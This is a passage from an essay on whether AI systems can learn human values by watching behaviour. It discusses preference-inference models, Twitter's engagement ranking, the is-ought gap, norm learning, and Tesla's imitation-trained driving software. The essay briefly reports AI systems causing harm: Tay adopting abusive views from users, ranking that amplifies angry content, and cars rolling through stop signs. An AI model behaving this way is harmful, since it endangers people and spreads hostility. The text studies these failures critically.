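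Researchers avoid this difficulty when they set the goal themselves. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination*, recorded 3,456 encounters between people who controlled a pedestrian and a car in a simple game, and used the players' combined score to separate good coordination from bad. An evening at home has no such score. Even where the goal is clear, the errors people make may differ from those they make in other settings. The father, for example, could be an excellent chess player who looks many moves ahead.

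Researchers can also build a particular weakness into the planner. Evans and colleagues inferred preferences together with biases such as hyperbolic discounting, which gives immediate rewards far more weight than rewards that come even slightly later. Suppose the father asks the robot on Monday not to buy cake that week, then buys one himself on Friday. A noisily rational model has to treat one of these choices as a slip, but a model with this bias can explain both as the choices of someone who would rather go without cake except when he could have it immediately.

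In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) compared programs that were given a simulated person's type of irrationality with programs that always assumed noisy rationality. The wrong assumption harmed inferences about the person's values far more than the irrationality itself did. For example, an agent that plans only a few steps ahead heads for a nearby reward and misses a much larger one further away. A program that assumes noisy rationality infers that the distant reward cannot be much larger.

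However, someone has to decide which biases to include. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, warns that the effects of beliefs and constraints left out of a model can be mistaken for part of the reward. Perhaps the father eats cake because his wife bakes it and he doesn't want to hurt her feelings. A robot whose model considers only love of cake and lack of willpower would wrongly choose one of those explanations.

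Some biases cannot be detected from people's choices alone. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied simulated users who choose repeatedly between options and learn from the results, but may misperceive those results. Suppose 80% of meals are good at one café and 60% at another, and a diner notices only half of the good meals. The diner perceives 40% and 30% of the meals as good, and so behaves exactly as an unbiased person would if the cafés really were that bad. Programs given only the choices identified the biased users 50% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

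Interfering can help detect confirmation bias, which makes people discount results that contradict what they already believe. If a user's favourite option suddenly fails every time, an unbiased user soon gives it up, while a biased user keeps choosing it. In the simulations, this separated the two kinds of user within 16 to 27 rounds. It wouldn't expose the diner who overlooks good meals, because that diner perceives bad meals normally. Biechy and colleagues also warn that 16 failures in a row would be far too disruptive for real users, and that fabricating results should not be allowed. Their impossibility proof applies only to an observer who cannot see the results, so a robot that could tell good meals from bad ones would be in a better position.

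Finally, the father has said that he wants to stop, and it would be odd to ignore this. But speech is behaviour too, and it also comes from a planner, so he may mean what he says or he may say it because his doctor is listening. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people's judgements of their own rationality are unstable. When Slovic and Tversky gave people a well-known puzzle about choosing between gambles, the participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Even the order of the questions can affect what people say they value. This is more worrying than the changes of mind, since someone who changes his mind after hearing a good argument may have learned something.

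People can probably say what they were paying attention to more reliably than they can say how rational they were. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) uses this by having the robot ask people to demonstrate a task again while attending to features they seem to have neglected. The robot then relies on the new demonstrations for those features and gives the original ones less weight. If someone wasn't thinking about the laptop underneath while showing a robot how to carry a cup, the robot would not conclude that they didn't mind the laptop getting wet. However, the researchers chose these weights using simulated feedback, so real people may need different ones.

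### How wrong can the model be?

Each of these remedies relies on a model of how people decide, and every such model is at least slightly wrong. This would be tolerable if small errors in the model caused only small errors in the inferred rewards.

Hong and colleagues prove that when actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel, a person can behave almost exactly as the model predicts and still lead the program to infer a badly wrong reward. The squared error can be more than half of the largest possible. But to prove this, they had to invent a person who behaves oddly at precisely the actions that happen to be in the data, which is unlikely in practice.

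The hopeful result is an upper limit on the average error:

E‖θ̃ − θ\*‖² ≤ (2/c) E[D(π\* ‖ π̃)]

θ\* stands for the numbers that define the true reward function, and θ̃ for the program's estimate of them. D measures how far the person's real behaviour, π\*, differs from what the model, π̃, predicts for someone with the true rewards. The letter E means an average, over possible datasets on the left and over the situations the person encounters on the right. The number c measures how sharply the probabilities of actions depend on the rewards. If the model's error halves, so does the limit.

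This requires an assumption about how choices respond to rewards. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding must never make them switch to vanilla. Most behaviour probably satisfies this assumption, although Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem where it fails. The limit is also of little use for the father if his β really is −1, because a model with β = 1 would be very wrong about him. It would predict that someone who dislikes cake by 1.39 eats it on 20% of nights, but he eats it on 80%.

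Hong and colleagues also tested the idea on people. Ten volunteers played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad, and they often crashed because they did not allow properly for gravity. The program had to infer from their play where the pad was. The more closely its model matched how people really play, the smaller its error, with no sudden failures. This is encouraging, but the unknown reward was just the horizontal position of the pad, which is much easier to describe than what a family values.

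Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are more pessimistic. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies in the same order and 0.5 means that they are nearly unrelated. They prove that if the program's assumed value of γ, the number that makes later rewards count for less, is wrong by any amount, it cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred and true rewards. The same is true if the program is slightly wrong about what actions lead to.

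For example, suppose a program assumes that γ is 0.95. It could add a bonus of 950 to the father's inferred reward for every step that ends in the kitchen, and a penalty of 1,000 for every step that begins there. The penalty comes one step after the bonus, so it counts as 0.95 × 1,000 = 950, and the two cancel. The program predicts the same behaviour with or without them. But if the father's real γ is 0.96, the penalty counts as 960, and being in the kitchen lowers his total reward by 10 points, far more than the 1.39 at stake in the cake.

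Hong and colleagues reached a milder conclusion about the same kind of error, partly because they assumed that only one reward function fits the data, which rules out such additions. In practice, a program built to select small rewards would probably exclude these additions too. Skalse and Abate accept that limiting the candidate reward functions might make the method work, as long as the true one remains among them. Their theorems therefore show only that a nearly correct model does not guarantee success, not that inference usually fails.

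A wrong value for β is much less serious. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse and Abate proved that a program can assume any size of β and still rank all policies correctly, because the mistake only rescales the rewards. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) confirms this. It also shows that when demonstrators are slightly mistaken about the aim of the task, the reward that the program learns from them works about as well in new environments as the one they were actually pursuing. That result assumes that a reward close to the true one would explain the demonstrators' behaviour, and we don't know whether this is true of the father.

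In practice, even the size of β can matter. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested wrong values of β on simulated agents whose behaviour ranged from random to optimal, and found that slightly underestimating people's rationality is safer than overestimating it. This result probably differs from the theorem because the theorem assumes perfect knowledge of the person's policy, while a program with limited data has to decide how much to infer from each choice. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) varies β with the context when a program learns from people's comparisons of chatbot answers, to reduce the effect of cognitive biases. This seems sensible, but lowering β only gives a biased judgement less weight, and does not recover what the person would have said without the bias.

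It is also hard to infer the preferences of someone who is still learning what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), which Russell co-wrote, shows that it isn't enough for the person to learn to choose well in the long run. They may quickly stop trying bad options, and then an observer can't tell how bad each one was. If the learner is noisily rational, the researchers can limit the error in the inferred preferences according to how often the learner visits each situation. But they point out that perfect noisy rationality would require the learner to know already how good every action is.

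A program may also give no sign that its model of how people decide is wrong. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), the method still produces a well-defined reward function when people do not decide in the way the model assumes, but that function may not be theirs.

### What people click and what they say they want

Social media feeds are probably the largest use of behaviour to infer preferences. A platform predicts which posts a person will engage with and shows those first. In April 2023, for example, Twitter (now X) predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replying to a tweet and lingering on it for at least two minutes. Ranking tweets this way treats engagement as a sign that people want to see the tweet, much as a robot might treat an empty plate as a sign that the father wanted cake.

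*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 806 Twitter users in the United States over two weeks in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and hid them during collection. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all of these tweets in random order, including what emotions each tweet expressed and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses and analysis.

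The table gives the difference in ratings between Twitter's selection and the newest tweets in standard deviations, which measure how widely ratings of the newest tweets varied.

| Participants' ratings | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger that the author expressed | +0.47 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the opposing political side | −0.17 |
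| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Among political tweets alone, the difference in authors' anger was 0.75. Twitter's internal experiments had found that its ranking made people spend more time on the platform, so by that measure they preferred it. When asked, users preferred the ranking only slightly overall, and for political tweets they preferred the list of the newest tweets.

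This is good evidence that what people do can differ from their considered preferences, meaning what they say they want when they stop to think. The comparison controls for whom people follow, so their choice of accounts doesn't fully explain the anger in Twitter's selection. But the gap is modest, and for most content engagement was a slightly better guide to those preferences than recency. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users overall, and each rated about twenty tweets in a row, which may have tired some of them.

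The study covers a single moment, but a ranking can change people's behaviour over time, including whom they follow. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a similar problem with manipulative adverts, where a system shows someone an advert, the person buys the product, and the system infers that they really like it. A system that learns from behaviour it has influenced may partly measure its own influence.

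Milli and colleagues also tried ranking tweets by what people said they wanted. Each participant had rated roughly twenty tweets, and the researchers picked the ten that the participant most wanted to see. These were happier, less angry and less partisan than Twitter's selection. However, they included fewer tweets from the opposing political side, and hostility fell mainly because there were fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. People's considered preferences can evidently be partisan too. When the researchers broke ties between equally rated tweets by choosing the less hostile ones, hostility fell sharply and readers did not see more from their own side. That improvement came from the researchers' judgement that hostility is bad, not from anything the participants had done or said.

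## Does what people do show what a robot ought to do?

A robot could know exactly what the members of its household value and still not know whether it should adopt their values. Suppose the family throws its dead leaves over the fence into the neighbour's garden every autumn. They like a tidy lawn, and they have thought about the neighbour and don't much care, so they aren't acting by mistake or from weakness of will. A robot with a perfect record of their behaviour and a perfect model of their minds would know all this, but not whether it ought to throw the leaves over the fence too.

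### From facts to duties

In 1739, the philosopher David Hume pointed out that facts alone never entail a conclusion about what ought to be done, a problem known as the is-ought gap. For example, "the family throws its leaves over the fence" does not entail "the robot ought to throw the leaves over the fence", even if we add how often the family does it or how much they enjoy the result. The conclusion follows only if we add a bridging premise, such as "the robot ought to do whatever the family does". But that premise is also a claim about what ought to be done, so facts alone can't entail it either.

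Philosophers still argue about how strong the gap between facts and moral conclusions is, partly because logic allows a moral claim to be added to a factual one with "or". Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018), in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of someone who starts from the fact that few people tell the truth and validly concludes that either not everyone is truthful or deception is ethical. The premise does not support the part about ethics, and "or deception is wicked" would follow just as well. They therefore rely on a modest version of the gap, which says only that facts cannot support a moral conclusion in a way that matters.

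The gap means that a dataset can't be the whole source of a robot's duties, though ethics may still have right answers and facts about people may still be relevant to it. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) applies this point to value alignment, the task of making AI systems act in accordance with human values. He considers three methods that seem to spare engineers from writing down moral principles. A machine could imitate a moral expert, infer values from large datasets about many people, or take part in a simulated evolution in which only the most moral agents survive.

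Each method still requires someone to make a moral decision. Engineers would have to decide who the expert is, which simulated agents are the most moral, or whose behaviour to leave out of a large dataset. Gabriel concludes that inference from human data cannot solve value alignment by itself, because people can be wrong in both what they do and what they believe. *Do androids dream of being good people?*, an essay on machine ethics, argues that when a machine learns from examples, people always rely on a moral theory, at least implicitly, to decide which behaviour to reward.

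A robot can learn from people who rank its options and correct its mistakes, as well as from a camera that records what the family does in the garden. Spizzirri (2026) argues in *The Specification Trap* that rankings and corrections are descriptive data too, so using them does not avoid the problem. Someone who ranked one option above another might have been expressing a deep ethical commitment or a passing whim, going along with others, misunderstanding the options, or trying to influence what the machine would do later. Spizzirri argues that no amount of further behavioural data can resolve this ambiguity.

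This argument confuses two problems. Whether the mother ranked an option highly on a whim is a factual question about her. Asking her again next month would give some evidence, although a robot needs assumptions about how she makes decisions before it can infer much from her answers. The is-ought gap would remain even if we knew the answer for certain, because she could be deeply committed to something wrong. So Spizzirri is right that rankings and corrections don't escape the gap, but the many possible motives behind them are not the reason.

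### Data on attitudes

Russell hoped that machines would learn from people's attitudes as well as their actions. His Edge essay draws a comparison with customary international law, which takes both into account. Under the International Law Commission's *Identification of customary international law* (2018), a customary rule exists only if there is a general practice and states accept that practice as law. Without this acceptance, which lawyers call *opinio juris*, even a very regular practice does not create a rule.

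A robot that applied the same test at home could begin to tell the family's duties from their habits. If the family apologised for feeding the cat late but never for eating late themselves, the robot could reasonably infer that they felt obliged to feed the cat on time but not to eat on time.

However, their sense of obligation is another fact about them. The law can derive a rule from such facts because it already includes the premise that a general practice which states accept as law is binding. That premise is plausible for law, where acceptance is a large part of what makes something a rule, but a similar premise is much less plausible for morality. In the eighteenth century, many states took part in the slave trade and regarded it as lawful. A machine that learned from their practice and attitudes could have described the law of the time accurately, but it would have been badly wrong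 about how to treat people.

The machine could also have read abolitionist writing, but as with the criticism of *The Birth of a Nation*, it would have needed some reason to side with the abolitionists while they were in the minority.

### Which premise to add

Many researchers would accept all this and add a bridging premise, such as "Machines ought to have our values." Facts about our values would then entail conclusions about what machines ought to do. Kim and colleagues agree that this argument is valid but give two reasons to reject the premise. Most people cheat a little, and machines that imitated this would cause harm. People also don't want to have all the values they observe in each other, so it would be odd to want machines to have them all.

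The second reason works only if "our values" means the values that people's behaviour reveals. If a defender says it means the values we would stand by, then observing behaviour is no longer enough, and the defender has to explain how a machine should tell these values from the rest.

One proposal, which Kim and colleagues discuss, is to collect people's votes on whom a self-driving car should save and treat the option with the most points as the right one. They object that voting may be the best way to make political decisions but is a poor test of what is right. In 1838, for example, delegates in Pennsylvania voted by 77 to 45 to deny Black men the vote. A better electoral system would not have helped, since the people whose rights were at stake had no say in the result.

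Another approach is to rely on people who have thought hard about ethics. The philosopher W. D. Ross wrote in 1930 that the moral convictions of thoughtful and well-educated people are "the data of ethics", much as sense perceptions are the data of natural science. Susan and Michael Anderson followed him when they trained their elder-care system on ethicists' verdicts. But Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, cite research that found professional ethicists' intuitions to be as vulnerable to bias and irrelevant factors as other people's.

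This is a good reason not to treat ethicists as infallible, but it doesn't refute Ross. We also make mistakes about what we see, and scientists correct for them by checking one observation against others. Ethics has fewer independent checks. When two thermometers disagree, we can put both in melting ice and see which one reads zero, but we have no comparable test when two thoughtful people disagree about the leaves.

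A more promising premise is that a robot ought to do what people would approve of after careful thought. This allows for people's mistakes and makes data very useful, since surveys and long conversations can reveal what people think once they know the facts and have heard the other side. However, the family has already thought about the leaves and still approves of throwing them over the fence. The robot would have to consult the neighbour as well to get a better answer, and no fact about the family entails that his opinion counts.

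The same applies to Russell's later view, in the passage Gardels reprinted, that machines should predict people's preferences instead of having moral values of their own. The robot has a reason to bag the leaves if the neighbour's preferences count. But "everyone's preferences count" is a moral premise, and the people who buy a household robot may not share it.

Gabriel accepts that people will go on disagreeing about morality. He thinks the main task is to find fair principles for AI that people with very different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection, not to discover which moral theory is true. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) makes a compatible proposal in which a minimum standard applies everywhere, local norms apply within it, and a system can adapt to individual users only within both. It also recommends that researchers not call the general preferences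 they have collected "human values" unless they can justify that step. With such a minimum in place, the family could choose when the robot rakes the lawn but not where it dumps the leaves. Someone still has to decide what goes into the minimum, and deciding what is fair is itself a value judgment.

Spizzirri says that assuming a moral framework and using data to fill in the details only moves the gap between what people do and what a robot ought to do. He mainly objects to the assumption that a single utility function can represent people's values. He regards this as a moral commitment disguised as a modelling choice, and cites Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. Berlin's view is influential but contested, so Spizzirri goes too far in saying it shows that the assumption is false. But he is right that the assumption doesn't come from the data.

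None of these premises closes the gap between what people do and what a robot ought to do. This is less of a problem than it may seem, because every argument about what someone ought to do has a normative premise, and people still manage to make decisions. Hardly anyone would dispute that a robot making breakfast ought to make the drink its owner likes, so the robot can learn nearly everything else it needs from data. The premise matters far more when the robot's actions affect someone who isn't its owner, or when the owner may be wrong about what is owed to them. Stating the premise openly also lets people argue about it, which is difficult when it is hidden in the choice of training data.

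### Letting data supply only the facts

Kim and colleagues propose a stricter separation between norms and data. The norms would come from moral principles that philosophers can defend independently, and data would supply only the facts needed to apply them. Those facts could include what people value, but they could never be the source of a principle.

One of their three principles is the generalization principle, which comes from Kant's idea that we should act only in ways that we could want everyone to act. If I think certain reasons justify my action, I must in consistency think that they justify the same action for anyone else to whom they apply. I must therefore be able to believe that everyone could act this way without undermining my own reasons. Kim and colleagues write this as

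◇ₐP(∀x(C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a))

Here a is the agent, C(a) means that the reasons apply to a, and A(a) means that a performs the action. The part beginning with ∀x describes a world in which everyone takes these reasons to justify the action and acts on them. The symbol ∧ means "and", P means that it is physically possible for everything in the brackets to be true together, and ◇ₐ means that a can rationally believe this.

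Kim and colleagues' first example is a person who steals a watch from an open display because they want one and can get away with it. If everyone stole under these conditions, the shop would install security, and the thief could no longer get away with it. The theft fails the test because the thief can't rationally believe that everyone could steal for these reasons and still get away with it. Whether shops would react like this is a factual question, and Kim and colleagues suggest asking shop owners.

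They apply the same test to an ambulance that uses its siren on every trip, emergency or not, to arrive sooner. If all ambulances did this, other drivers might learn to ignore sirens, and the siren would no longer save time. Here too, data on drivers' behaviour would settle whether the plan passes. For a self-driving ambulance, the agent is the person who designs its software, so the designer's reasons are the ones that matter.

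The family's reasons for throwing the leaves over the fence are that they want a clear lawn and that this will give them one. If everyone did this, the neighbour's leaves would come back over the fence and the lawn would not stay clear, so the plan would fail. This result is impressive because it doesn't depend on the family caring about the neighbour, and it would not have come from any record of their behaviour.

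However, the test is less reliable than this suggests. Suppose the only neighbour is too frail to throw anything back. The lawn would then stay clear even if everyone who could do the same did so, so the plan would pass the test, even though it seems worse than before. Kim and colleagues can reply that generalization is only one necessary condition. They also require that an action create at least as much total welfare as any other permissible option, and that it not interfere with other people's ethical plans without their consent. At least one of these requirements would probably rule out throwing leaves into a frail neighbour's garden.

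The test can also forbid something harmless. Suppose a designer programs a robot to shop at eight in the morning because the shop is quiet then. If everyone shopped at eight, the shop would be crowded, so the plan fails the test. If the designer instead describes the plan as shopping whenever the shop is quiet, it passes, because people following it would spread out over the day. Kim and colleagues require the plan to include the most general reasons that the agent takes as justifying the action, which favours the second description, but somebody has to judge which reasons those are.

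Facts about popular opinion can matter a great deal under this approach. In some places, drivers on a main road expect others to push in from side streets and make room for them, while elsewhere pushing in would cause accidents. A self-driving car that aims to maximise welfare should therefore behave differently in the two places, even though its aim is the same in both. Its designers could survey local drivers to learn how it should behave in each.

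This proposal doesn't infer what a robot ought to do from what people do, since all its normative content comes from the principles. But it doesn't show where correct principles come from. Kim and colleagues say they are not trying to defend the ones they chose, and philosophers have disagreed about Kant's principles for more than two centuries. Their approach suits designers who are confident about a few principles but unsure of the facts, and there may not be many such designers.

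### How people learn norms

Children learn what they ought to do from the people around them, which might suggest that the gap between what people do and what they ought to do is no obstacle in practice. *Moral Learning* (Nichols, 2026), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reviews how this learning happens. Nearly every culture has moral prohibitions, but cultures differ over whom these protect, so people must learn much of their morality. The Mbuti, a people of the central African rainforest, for example, think it wrong to steal from one another but acceptable to steal from outsiders.

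Children start with some responses to others' distress, though. In a 1971 experiment, newborns cried more at a recording of another newborn crying than at a synthetic cry or equally loud white noise. In a 1981 study, six-month-old babies seldom became upset when another baby cried, and often leaned towards the other baby or touched it. In a 1964 study, most rhesus monkeys went hungry rather than pull a chain that delivered food to them and an electric shock to another monkey.

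None of this proves that suffering is bad, since these reactions are also facts about what people do. But a child who recoils from another's distress already has something that works like a bridging premise and can use it to make sense of what adults say. A robot lacks this unless its designers build it in.

Children learn a lot from what other people tell them. May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, reports Nichols's argument that parents simply state rules such as "respect your elders", so people don't learn them the way a rat learns to avoid the electrified corner of its cage. May agrees but adds that parents rarely explain the exceptions. Children probably work out that white lies are often acceptable, partly by noticing that people don't punish such lies and that hearing one doesn't hurt much.

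Testimony is useful for training robots on text, because text is full of people telling each other what not to do. But a child who concludes that hitting is wrong because his mother says so is relying on another bridging premise. He assumes that mothers are reliable about right and wrong, which is sometimes false.

### What is common and what people approve of

People who learn by watching also need to distinguish what most people in a group do from what they approve or disapprove of. Psychologists call these descriptive and injunctive norms. The two often coincide, but not always. Suppose everyone in a household drinks milk straight from the carton when alone but complains on catching someone else doing it. A robot that counted actions would conclude that this is how the family drinks milk, and would serve it to guests in the carton.

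According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition*, a group's rules usually appear as common behaviour that social pressure maintains. A newcomer must first recognise which behaviours a rule governs and then infer the rule. Complaints, apologies and attempts to hide something are therefore better evidence of a norm than how often a behaviour occurs, and a dataset without them lacks much of what a learner needs.

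People are not very good at this distinction themselves. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* reports that children and adults disapprove of behaviour that is merely unusual, even in animals. So switching from data on actions to data on disapproval doesn't fully solve the problem. Some of the disapproval will be a reaction to unfamiliar behaviour, and a robot that learned from it might treat a guest's unusual table manners as an offence.

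Imitating common behaviour can work where people behave well. Kim and colleagues describe a robot wheelchair, built by Johnson and Kuipers, that learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians who did so. They add that it would become a "demon wheelchair" if it learned from the jostling crowds on a New York street. Johnson and Kuipers made a moral choice when they picked polite pedestrians for it to learn from, though perhaps they didn't think of it as one.

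### Working out how far a rule extends

Even when a child knows that a rule exists, a few examples don't settle how far it extends. According to Nichols and others, children decide using the size principle: when several hypotheses fit the evidence and one lies inside another, the smallest is the most probable. In May's illustration, a friend has dice with between six and ten sides, picks one at random and rolls it twelve times, and every roll is below six. Any of the dice could have produced these rolls, but if she has one of each, the six-sided die is about 459 times as likely as the ten-sided one, because each particular number comes up on it with probability 1/6 instead of 1/10, and (10/6)¹² is about 459.

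The same reasoning applies to rules. Suppose parents scold a child for dropping litter in the kitchen, then in the hall, then on the lawn. The child considers two rules. The narrow rule forbids litter in these three places and on the family's patio. The wide rule forbids it in those four places and in four more at the neighbour's house. If each scolding is a random example of what the rule forbids, the chance that it is for any particular one of the family's four places is 1/4 under the narrow rule and 1/8 under the wide one.

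| Scoldings so far | Probability under the narrow rule | Probability under the wide rule | Odds for the narrow rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 2 to 1 |
| 2 | 1/16 | 1/64 | 4 to 1 |
| 3 | 1/64 | 1/512 | 8 to 1 |

Three examples therefore favour the narrow rule by 2³, or 8 to 1. If the child thought the two rules equally likely beforehand, the narrow rule now has a probability of 8/9, or about 89%. A single scolding for littering next door would rule it out.

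Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, used the size principle to explain why people often take a rule to forbid doing something but not to forbid allowing it to happen. People drew this conclusion after just one example of someone breaking the rule on purpose. One example gives odds of only 2 to 1 in the table, so the size principle may not be the full explanation. Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, suggest that people have noticed that most rules they know forbid actions, and expect a new rule to do the same. If nine out of ten earlier rules were of this kind, the odds after one example would be 9 × 2, or 18 to 1.

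The inference in the table also depends on how the examples came about. If the child chooses where to drop litter, both rules predict a scolding in the kitchen, in the hall and on the lawn, so the three scoldings favour neither rule. A robot that learns only from corrections of its own actions is in the same position. If its programmers assumed that the corrections were random examples, it would become far too confident that the neighbour's garden doesn't matter.

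Even if the sampling is fair and the child reasons perfectly, the child will probably still conclude that littering next door is fine. May notes that the size principle can explain how people come to accept rules that forbid stealing only from members of their own community, or that give the vote only to men. Learning such a rule can be entirely rational. As he points out, the evidence is mainly what parents or society treat as a violation, which isn't necessarily a good guide to ethics.

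### Luck in one's community

Olson (2022), in *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics*, argues that a machine that learns norms only from the people around it gets them right only by luck, because all its normative beliefs depend on what those people happen to believe. In another community, it would have learned the opposite just as readily. Olson's example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from the Twitter users it talked to. Tay was soon calling feminism a "cancer", though it also said that it loved feminism, and Microsoft took it down the day it was released.

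Olson thinks it is harmless to depend on others for conventions, such as wearing a suit to a meeting, because there is nothing to get right beyond what people expect. Morality is different, and children seem to grasp this early. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, three- and four-year-olds typically say that hitting would be wrong even if no rule forbade it and adults allowed it.

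Olson proposes giving machines a few very general moral axioms, such as the worth of a human being, to constrain what they learn. A machine could then record that a group of people hates outsiders without concluding that it should hate outsiders too. To measure how much a machine depends on the luck of its training, Olson would first train it on ordinary verdicts about what is wrong, then on the same verdicts reversed, with false exceptions such as permission to harm people in coffee shops. The second round should change its judgments about conventions but not about morality. Olson did not report running this test on any system.

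This would be a useful test of whether people can corrupt a machine with bad data, but a machine could pass by never changing its verdicts. Olson treats the original verdicts as correct, but if they came from the family with the leaves, a machine that passed would go on throwing leaves over the fence however many people told it to stop. Olson also takes seriously the objection that the axioms are just as empirical as anything else the machine learns, since it has them only because its programmers chose them. If the objection is right, whether the machine behaves well depends on who happens to program it instead of who its neighbours happen to be.

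People sometimes overcome bad luck in their upbringing. May discusses how quickly Americans' attitudes to gay people changed, across age groups and religious denominations. He thinks this happened largely because people discovered that someone they already loved was gay, and could not consistently respect that person's relationship while rejecting others like it. They noticed a conflict between values they already held, rather than deriving a new value from facts alone.

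A robot could look for such conflicts in what a household says and does. It might point out that the family would be furious if the neighbour threw his leaves onto their lawn. This reminder could well change their minds, and it requires no moral expert. But consistency doesn't determine which view they should give up. The family could also resolve the conflict by letting the neighbour throw his leaves onto their lawn.

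## What happened when cars learned from human drivers?

Driving is a good test of learning from human behaviour because people drive a great deal and the law sets out fairly exactly how they should do it. The largest attempt so far is probably Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD). Despite the name, the version Tesla sells to car owners is a driver-assistance system. It steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over.

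### From written rules to graded clips

Version 11 of Tesla's FSD contained over 300,000 lines of C++ code, including code for recognising and handling roundabouts. In August 2023 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, livestreamed a drive through Palo Alto in a car running version 12, and said that almost none of this code was left. The new version used a neural network that had learned to drive from video from Tesla customers' cars, which is imitation learning on a huge scale. It had no code for slowing down for speed bumps, giving cyclists room or stopping at stop signs, as Kothari (2023) reports in *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive*. Dhaval Shroff, an engineer on the project, said that the network "learns from millions of examples of what humans have done", according to Tesla North's *Tesla Developed FSD 12 in 8 Months* (2023). Teslarati reports that the network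 needed more than a million clips before it began to perform well.

However, Tesla trained the network only on human data from situations that the driver had handled well, Shroff says in a passage from Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, quoted in Greenspun (2023). Workers, many in Buffalo, New York, graded the clips. Musk told them to look for things "a five-star Uber driver would do".

Russell worried that a machine needs some way to tell which humans to leave out, and Tesla dealt with this by paying people to decide. That is sensible, but it means the network learned from the graders' judgments as well as the drivers' behaviour. The graders' standard also matters. Passengers rate Uber drivers and probably care about comfort and arriving on time, but a pedestrian who had to step back onto the kerb can't leave a rating. A grader who took Musk's instruction literally would have had little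 reason to mark down someone who drove smoothly through an empty junction without stopping.

### Half a percent of drivers

During the livestream, the car slowed at one stop sign, rolled over the painted line and carried on. Ashok Elluswamy, who led Tesla's Autopilot software team, said the company's data showed that only 0.5% of people really stop at stop signs. Musk said Tesla had artificially trained the system to make full stops because regulators insisted on them, though the car's behaviour on this drive suggests that the training had not entirely worked.

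Suppose Tesla has a million recordings of drivers at stop signs. About 5,000 show a full stop and 995,000 show the car rolling through. A faithful imitator would stop fully at one sign in 200, and as an imitator it would be doing its job perfectly. Programmers could change this by making each full stop count as several examples during training. If each one counts w times, full stops make up this share of the total weight:

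0.005w / (0.005w + 0.995)

For a share of 99%, w has to be 99 × 199 = 19,701, because the target is 99 full stops for every rolling stop and the recordings contain 199 rolling stops for every full stop.

| Share of training weight that should be full stops | Times each full stop must count |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1 |
| 50% | 199 |
| 90% | 1,791 |
| 99% | 19,701 |
| 99.9% | 198,801 |

The recordings give no reason to choose one row of this table over another. The 99% target comes from the traffic rule, but it is a compromise, since the rule requires a full stop every time. No weight achieves 100% unless the programmers delete the rolling stops. Tesla may have used another method, such as collecting more clips of careful drivers, but any method would need a target from outside the data.

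Making full stops 99% of the weighted training data also doesn't guarantee that the car will stop at 99% of signs. Suppose pedestrians are waiting at 8,000 of the million stops, and drivers stop fully at half of those. That accounts for 4,000 of the 5,000 full stops, and the other 1,000 happen among the 992,000 stops where nobody is waiting. If each full stop counts 19,701 times, most of the extra weight goes to the stops with pedestrians, where drivers already behaved fairly well. A network that can see pedestrians will then stop for practically all of them, but it will still roll through about one in 21 junctions where nobody is waiting.

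The 0.5% figure is uncertain because Elluswamy gave it in conversation during a drive, and it must depend on how strictly Tesla defined stopping. A driver who slows to half a mile an hour may feel that they have stopped. But the correction would still be large even if the true figure were ten times higher. At 5%, each full stop would have to count 1,881 times to reach 99%.

### The rolling stops that programmers wrote

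Tesla's cars had rolled through stop signs before, for a different reason. Tesla introduced a "rolling stop" function in October 2020, according to the recall report it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037*, 2022). The function let cars pass through junctions where every road has a stop sign, without coming to a complete stop. Hill (2022) reports that if seven conditions held, the car could roll through at up to 5.6 miles an hour, which is 2.5 metres, or about half the car's length, each second.

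Tesla met NHTSA twice in January 2022 and decided the day after the second meeting to recall cars whose FSD Beta software let them roll through stop signs. The Drive's *Tesla Recalls 54,000 Cars With FSD Beta for Rolling Through Stop Signs* reports that the recall covered 53,822 cars. Tesla knew of no crashes that the function had caused, and a software update disabled it.

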